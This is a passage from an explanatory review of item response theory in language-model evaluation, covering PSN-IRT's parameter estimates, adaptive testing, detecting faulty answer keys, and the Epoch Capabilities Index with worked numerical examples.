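That conclusion depends heavily on the upper limit. An item with GPQA Diamond's average parameters has a difficulty of only 0.19, but a model with an ability of 3 would get it wrong 40% of the time because the curve levels off at a 64% chance of success. A two-parameter curve with the same discrimination and the same 60% chance of success at that ability would have a difficulty of about 2.5. Its slope there would be 0.21 instead of 0.03, giving the item much more headroom.

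The fit can make a hard question look like an easy one with a low ceiling on the chance of a correct answer. Tests such as GSM8K were probably too easy for the best models, but the difficulty estimates are poor evidence that GPQA Diamond was also too easy.

### Upper limits and guessing rates

Zhou and colleagues interpret low upper limits as a sign of badly designed questions, but Land and Bikel note that a low limit can also mean that a question is too hard for the best models tested. An average limit of 0.64 would stop any model from scoring much above 64% on GPQA Diamond, but gpt-oss later scored between 74% and 80% in Epoch AI's tests. Much of the apparent ceiling therefore reflected the ability of the 12 models tested.

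High guessing rates are similarly weak evidence of contamination. Zhou and colleagues found many items with unusually high rates and concluded that some answers had probably leaked into training data. Their example, a multiple-choice question about the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's research on memory, has a guessing rate of 0.75, and its content is available online.

The estimate of $c$ comes mainly from only four weak models. If three of the four get a question right, a guessing rate of about 0.75 fits well. But if four models guess at random among four options, at least three will be right on about 5% of questions, or about 700 of the 14,042 in MMLU. Weak models may also know some of the answers rather than guess.

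Luck can't explain other guessing rates, such as the averages of 0.15 on GSM8K and 0.16 on HumanEval, because a model has to produce a number or a working program and would almost never succeed by guessing. Weak models probably solved some of these problems properly. Testing the models on new questions of the same kind would be a much better check for leaked answers than guessing rates.

### Rankings from 1,000 selected items

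Zhou and colleagues combined human voters' rankings from Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena and compared them with rankings from different sets of benchmark items. Among the strong models, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.24 with all 41,871 items and 0.90 with the 1,000 items that had the most Fisher information.

These values are 5/21 and 19/21, which implies seven models and 21 pairs. The full set of items ranked eight pairs opposite to the voters, and the selected items ranked only one that way. Choosing 400 items by Fisher information left three pairs reversed, while 1,000 random items did no better than the full set. Choosing the most discriminating items gave the strong models nearly identical scores, as the worked example suggests.

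A tau of 0.90 is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven models, because just 7 of their 5,040 possible orders agree that well with a given ranking. The full set of items had a tau of 0.24, and 28% of the possible orders score at least that high, so it gave almost no evidence of agreement with voters.

Noise in the benchmark scores doesn't explain that low agreement either. The seven models' scores on all the items had a standard deviation of about 3 points, while the standard error of each score is at most about 0.25 points because there are so many items, assuming they are independent. The full set seems to measure something different from what the voters preferred.

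When weak models were included, tau rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. If ten models were ranked, which gives 45 pairs, these values fit a improvement of one pair, from eight reversed on the full set to seven on the selected items.

If both comparisons used the same models and items, the selection corrected the order of seven pairs of strong models but put six pairs that included a weak model in the wrong order. The scores support this, since their standard deviation across the ten models was about 21 points on all the items but only 6 on the selected ones, so the weak models scored close to the strong ones. A leaderboard built from these 1,000 items could place some weak models above much better ones.

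In these comparisons, Zhou and colleagues ranked models that were also among the 12 they used to choose the items. A fairer test would use some models to choose the items and rank others. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, refitted the method to 29,309 of the items and tested how well smaller selections reproduced the ranking given by the whole set. Scores on the 1,000 items with the most information gave a tau of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for random items. The selection was meant to change the ranking, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it shows that the selected items are a poor substitute for the full set.

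### Four parameters from 12 answers

PSN-IRT estimates four parameters for each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers, for a total of 167,484 item parameters from about half a million answers. Twelve answers can form only $2^{12}$, or 4,096, patterns, so on average more than ten items share each pattern. If two items have the same pattern, the answers provide no evidence that their parameters differ.

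Zhou and colleagues checked the stability of the parameters by fitting PSN-IRT to random subsets of the items. The estimates correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full set. But each item kept the same 12 answers, so this doesn't show whether the parameters would be stable with other models. Even with the same answers, the correlation for difficulty fell from 0.90 with 30% of the items to 0.74 with 50%, which suggests that the fitting itself is unstable.

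In the comparison of rankings from split test data described earlier, PSN-IRT reversed no pairs of models, and the best older four-parameter methods reversed one in 66. The advantage is tiny, and three older methods also reversed no pairs (a tau of 1) in versions with fewer parameters.

PSN-IRT predicts answers better than the older methods, with an accuracy of 80.0% compared with about 72%. Most of this gain seems to come from the neural networks rather than the extra parameters, because a one-parameter PSN-IRT reached 79.5%. The two-parameter version scored only 75.6%, although it could have matched the one-parameter version by giving every item the same discrimination. Differences between training runs could therefore easily be larger than the 0.5-point gain from using four parameters instead of one.

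Other researchers have struggled to fit four parameters even with many more language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about 170 language models for each benchmark, and the four-parameter model never did better than the two-parameter one on either of the standard criteria they used. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the three-parameter model, which should be impossible, because setting $d$ to 1 makes the two identical. Land and Bikel, who mainly wanted to find wrong labels, managed a four-parameter fit with 114 language models by estimating the abilities first and holding them fixed.

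In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four fitting methods, including a neural one like PSN-IRT, in 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. Both are true of a set of eight strong models and four weak ones. Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues as finding that even 30 models are too few to estimate item parameters well.

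Adding items makes the ability estimates more precise, but more precise item parameters require more models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that running the same 12 models again would reduce the noise in their answers but wouldn't increase the number of models. They suggest also using the probability a model assigns to the correct option, which contains more information than a right or wrong answer. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding models with only right-or-wrong answers. However, the probabilities are unavailable for many closed models.

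Mandujano Reyes tried to measure the uncertainty in PSN-IRT's ability estimates and found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were clearly different. That is hard to believe for a group that includes both DeepSeek-V3 and Vicuna 7B. With 29,309 independent items, the standard error of a score is at most 0.3 points, so simply comparing scores should separate most pairs. The uncertainty intervals are probably wide because of the approximation used to calculate them.

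A better way to check an IRT model is to simulate answers from known parameters and see whether fitting the model recovers those parameters. Bulut did this for a model with one difficulty per task, using 160 simulated leaderboards with roughly 27 to 54 runs each. The average correlation between estimated and true values was 0.96 for difficulty and 0.99 for ability. Real answers won't follow the formula as neatly as simulated ones, but the same test with 12 models and four parameters per item would show how much of PSN-IRT's item analysis to trust.

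## Using item response models to select questions, find errors and link benchmarks

Researchers use item response models to rank the language models that took a test, but also to test new models with fewer questions, find mistakes in answer keys and compare models that took different benchmarks.

### Small fixed subsets

Once researchers have estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination, a new model doesn't have to answer every item. Its answers to a small subset give an estimate of its ability $\theta$, and averaging its predicted chance of success over all $n$ items gives an estimate of its full score:

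$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j P_j(\theta)$$

Suppose half the items have a difficulty of −1, half have a difficulty of 1, and all have a discrimination of 1.5. A model with an ability of 0.5 has a 90% chance of answering each easier item correctly and a 32% chance for each harder one, so its predicted score is 61%. Two early projects, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, used item response theory to build small versions of well-known benchmarks.

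A small subset of questions is good for placing a model roughly. In this example, an error of 0.3 in the ability estimate would change the predicted score by about 7 points, far more than the gap between most neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### Adaptive testing

Much of a fixed subset is too easy for a strong model. Adaptive testing avoids this by choosing each item based on the answers so far. In the usual procedure, described in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the software picks the unused item with the most Fisher information at the model's current ability estimate, scores the answer, updates the estimate and repeats.

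This is how the first three steps could go if every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the estimate starts at 0:

| Difficulty of item | Answer | New ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | Right | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | Wrong | 0.58 |

The estimates include a prior, in this case a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The software doesn't always choose the item whose difficulty is closest to the model's ability. An item with a discrimination of 2 that is one unit too easy provides 0.42 units of information, while a matched item with a discrimination of 1 provides only 0.25.

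*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) compared this adaptive method with several others. The method ranked models more accurately than any of the others, and its scores varied less from one training step to the next. Picking items at random and estimating ability with the same formula was less accurate, but the difference shrank with more items. The adaptive method even did better than accuracy on the full benchmark, which weights every item equally.

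The savings come only after someone has run many models on the full benchmark to estimate the item parameters. Errors in those parameters matter more than usual because the software selects items with high estimated discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that such estimates can shrink a lot when other models are tested on the same items. The software may also give two models different items, which makes a paired comparison harder.

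### Models stronger than the ones used to fit the items

Adaptive testing saves much less on a model that is too strong for the benchmark. Take 1,000 items with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3, all with a discrimination of 1.5:

| Model's ability | Standard error with the best 50 items | Standard error with all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Fifty items measure the average model more precisely than the whole benchmark measures the strong model, so choosing items well can't make up for a lack of hard items.

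The item parameters may also be wrong for stronger models. If none of the models used to fit an item could solve it, their answers show that it is hard but not how hard. The four-parameter model can make this worse by setting a low upper limit on the probability of answering a hard item correctly, as in Zhou and colleagues' fit for GPQA Diamond. An adaptive test built on that fit would avoid many of those items because it would rate them as nearly useless for strong models. A fair test of the savings would therefore use items fitted on older models to evaluate newer ones.

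On a benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered, some of the items they still get "wrong" may have faulty answer keys. Item response theory can help find these items.

### Finding wrong answer keys

Stronger models should usually agree with an answer key more often than weaker ones if the key is right, and less often if it is wrong. Land and Bikel used this idea to look for errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K), and the other four are preference benchmarks, which ask a model to pick the best of several responses.

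The researchers collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the generally better models did better. They then fitted each item twice with the four-parameter formula, once with the upper limit $d$ set to 1 and once with it set to 0. Setting it to 0 gives

$$P = \frac{c}{1 + e^{a(\theta - b)}}$$

so the chance of matching the key falls towards zero as ability rises. Their indicator compares how well the two versions fit:

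$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive value means the falling curve fits the answers better, which suggests that the answer key is wrong.

Suppose four of the five weaker models match the answer key but only one of the five stronger models does. A rising curve can fit these results little better than a flat one that gives every model a 50% chance of matching, for an average log-likelihood of −0.69. A curve that falls from about 80% for the weaker models to 20% for the stronger ones has an average of about −0.50. The indicator is the difference, roughly 0.19.

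Land and Bikel found 874 items with a positive value. According to their reference labels, 81% of these had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the other items. Among the 200 items with the highest values, 95% had a wrong answer, not counting debatable items.

Nearly all the flagged items came from the preference benchmarks, where 6.6% of items were flagged, compared with 0.5% on the multiple-choice tests. On the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench, a test for models that score answers, 32% were flagged.

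Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for deciding which response was better. For example, both responses in one RM-Bench item correctly find an angle of 37° and differ mainly in layout. Other errors had passed into newer tests from two older benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, sometimes in many versions of the same question.

A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, worked almost as well in the top 200. Its precision there was 91.5%, or seven fewer correctly flagged items than the item response method. The gap between the two methods was larger over the whole list.

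The method also works with fewer models, though not with very few. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

### When strong models share a mistake

The reference labels behind the 95% figure came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models, and not from people checking the answers. Land and Bikel reviewed the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes defended an answer that was debatable.

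The check is partly circular because the indicator picks out items on which strong models disagree with the key, and other strong models then judge which answer is right. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the precision in the top 100 at 98%, but the remaining models could still make the same mistakes as GPT-5.4.

Suppose a question with four options has a correct key and a tempting wrong answer. Weak models guess, and 25% of them get it right. Strong models understand enough to be drawn to the tempting answer, and only 5% of them get it right. The chance of matching the key falls as ability rises, as it would if the key were wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the two cases can't be distinguished from the models' answers alone, and they treat the flagged items as a list for review.

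Deleting flagged items automatically would therefore be risky, because it would remove some of the best questions for exposing mistakes that all the leading models make and would raise those models' scores.

The indicator can also miss errors. Land and Bikel left out 1,685 items on which every model gave the same answer, not counting reward models (which score other models' answers). The answer key was correct for most of these items, but the researchers had to separately examine those where the models' shared answer differed from the key.

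A model trained on a benchmark's answers may match the wrong ones too. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the flagged answers on preference tasks, compared with 38% for similar models. If that difference held for all the flagged items, it would add about 2.6 points to the model's score on the preference benchmarks. Norman and colleagues found the top eight judges on RewardBench within 2.7 points of each other, so a 2.6-point advantage could change their order.

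Skywork hasn't released this model's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether it includes the flagged items. The model may instead have learned the same habits that produced the wrong labels, such as preferring a certain style.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory can also compare models that never took the same test. The best-known example for language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats each benchmark much like a single item. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

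$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

To see how linking works, suppose model A scores 50% on benchmark 1 and model B scores 50% on benchmark 2. Model C takes both and scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second. If both slopes are 0.1, benchmark 2 must be about 14 points harder than benchmark 1, so B is about 14 points more capable than A.

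The comparison depends heavily on model C. If C scored 80% on benchmark 1 only because its developer had prepared it for that test, and would otherwise have scored 70%, B's lead should be about 8 points. Preparing one model more for one test than for the other can distort the comparison between two other models. This is less serious when many models took both tests, unless most of their developers prepared for the same test.

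Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. To get an index score, a model needs results between 10% and 90% on at least four of them, after scores are adjusted to a common range. Some results come from developers, who may publish only the favorable ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. It warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily for benchmarks, which would make the index understate closed models' lead.

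The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes every other score. A gap on the index can correspond to very different gaps on individual benchmarks. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21:

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
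| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A five-point lead on the index corresponds to a lead of 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI for models near that benchmark's difficulty, but only half a percentage point for models as strong as today's leaders. The index can still separate those leaders because it also includes harder benchmarks.

In this formula, no finite capability gives an expected score of 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 46 points. Results on other benchmarks limit the effect of this choice, but 99.9% is still fairly arbitrary. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects to this step.

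### How far apart the leaders are

Several leading models have had nearly equal scores on the index. These are four released between April and July 2026, with 90% intervals from a table that Epoch AI published before it changed its method in November:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
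| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The gaps between models are small, but they are less uncertain than the intervals make them look. Each interval describes a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so it includes uncertainty about how far the scale stretches above 150. If that part of the scale should be 10% longer, a model at 165 moves to 166.5 and one at 170 moves to 172. The scores rise by 1.5 and 2 points, but the gap between them grows by only half a point.

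The new method is Bayesian, so it produces many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of a single best set. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of those sets in which its capability is higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

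The evidence that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 is strong, although the lead is small. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in November, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October. The evidence from the comparison with Opus 5.5 is much weaker, because a 72% probability corresponds to a lead of about 0.6 standard errors, and in October the two models shared first place.

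Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so this lead equals roughly four months of progress. By comparison, the change of method moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra came out later in November, and Hong reports that it and Fable 5.2 now hold the top two places.

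### Whether one scale is enough

All these probabilities assume that a single capability explains each model's results. A 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is "more capable" than Fable 5.1 doesn't mean a 99% chance that it is better at any particular job.

Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering make the difference clear. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares the two models using figures from before Astra's overall score rose to 169:

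| Score | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, which means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

The three-point gap in software is weaker evidence than a similar gap in general scores, because a domain score may depend on as few as two benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general scores predicted, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. Their weakness in mathematics was less consistent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general scores in that domain.

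Factor analysis offers a more formal way to test whether one ability is enough. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, applies it to the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 3,792 models from the first version and 1,543 from the second. Each version had six benchmarks. There are too few models to estimate parameters for every question, so Federiakin uses each model's average score $u$ on each benchmark:

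$$\log\frac{u_{mp}}{1-u_{mp}} = \mu_p + \lambda_p\theta_m + \omega_{mp}$$

Here $\mu_p$ is how easy benchmark $p$ is, $\lambda_p$ is how strongly its scores depend on the shared ability $\theta_m$, and $\omega_{mp}$ is whatever that ability doesn't explain. The formula is close to Epoch AI's, with $\lambda_p$ in place of the slope.

If one ability is enough to explain why benchmark scores are correlated, the parts of the scores it doesn't explain shouldn't be correlated between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the shared ability. Their correlation with each other should then be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If it is 0.85, they have something else in common, such as a second skill or the same question format. The researcher can add another ability to the statistical model or allow for an extra correlation between those two benchmarks.

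A single factor can fit thousands of varied models very well and still be a poor guide to the leaders. Suppose a model's mathematics and software scores each equal its general ability plus a separate talent for that subject, and each talent has a standard deviation of 2 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, the two scores have a correlation of 0.96, and one number seems enough to summarize them. Among leading models, whose general ability might have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.20 because the separate talents, which vary as much as before, now account for most of the differences in each score.

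This is why the strong common factor in Zhang and colleagues' results after equal training says little about how specialized the leading models are.

The meaning of the common factor also depends on which benchmarks are included. If Epoch AI added ten more software benchmarks, its general score would probably move closer to its software score. Federiakin points out that researchers can get contradictory results even for "mathematical ability" if one defines it as addition and subtraction and another as multiplication and division. Statistical linking can't determine which definition a user needs.

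### Several abilities instead of one

A multidimensional item response model gives each model several abilities. With two, the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - b)}}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe how much an item depends on each ability. Suppose model A has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in law, and model B has the reverse. On an item that depends only on mathematics, with $a_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$, A has an 88% chance and B has 50%. On an item that depends equally on both, with $a_1 = a_2 = 0.5$, they both have a 73% chance.

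The extra detail requires more data, because each ability needs enough benchmarks to measure it. The data also can't fully determine what the abilities are. The answers fit equally well whether the two numbers describe "mathematics" and "law" or "general ability" and "being better at mathematics than at law". Researchers have to settle this with further assumptions, for example that mathematics items don't depend on legal knowledge.

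A simpler approach is to keep the item parameters from a one-ability model and re-estimate each model's ability on each group of items. Land and Bikel did this and found that reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on factual questions. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability among the models tested. A single ability score would overstate how well those models answer factual questions.

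The top models on current leaderboards also specialize. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis composite index, but it leads on Terminal-Bench-Science. It also leads by 1,318 to 1,271 in a test of building interactive 3D scenes and by 79 to 75 in an early version of a robotics test. Ranking models by the composite index alone puts Fable 5.2 first, even for a robotics team that might do better with Astra.
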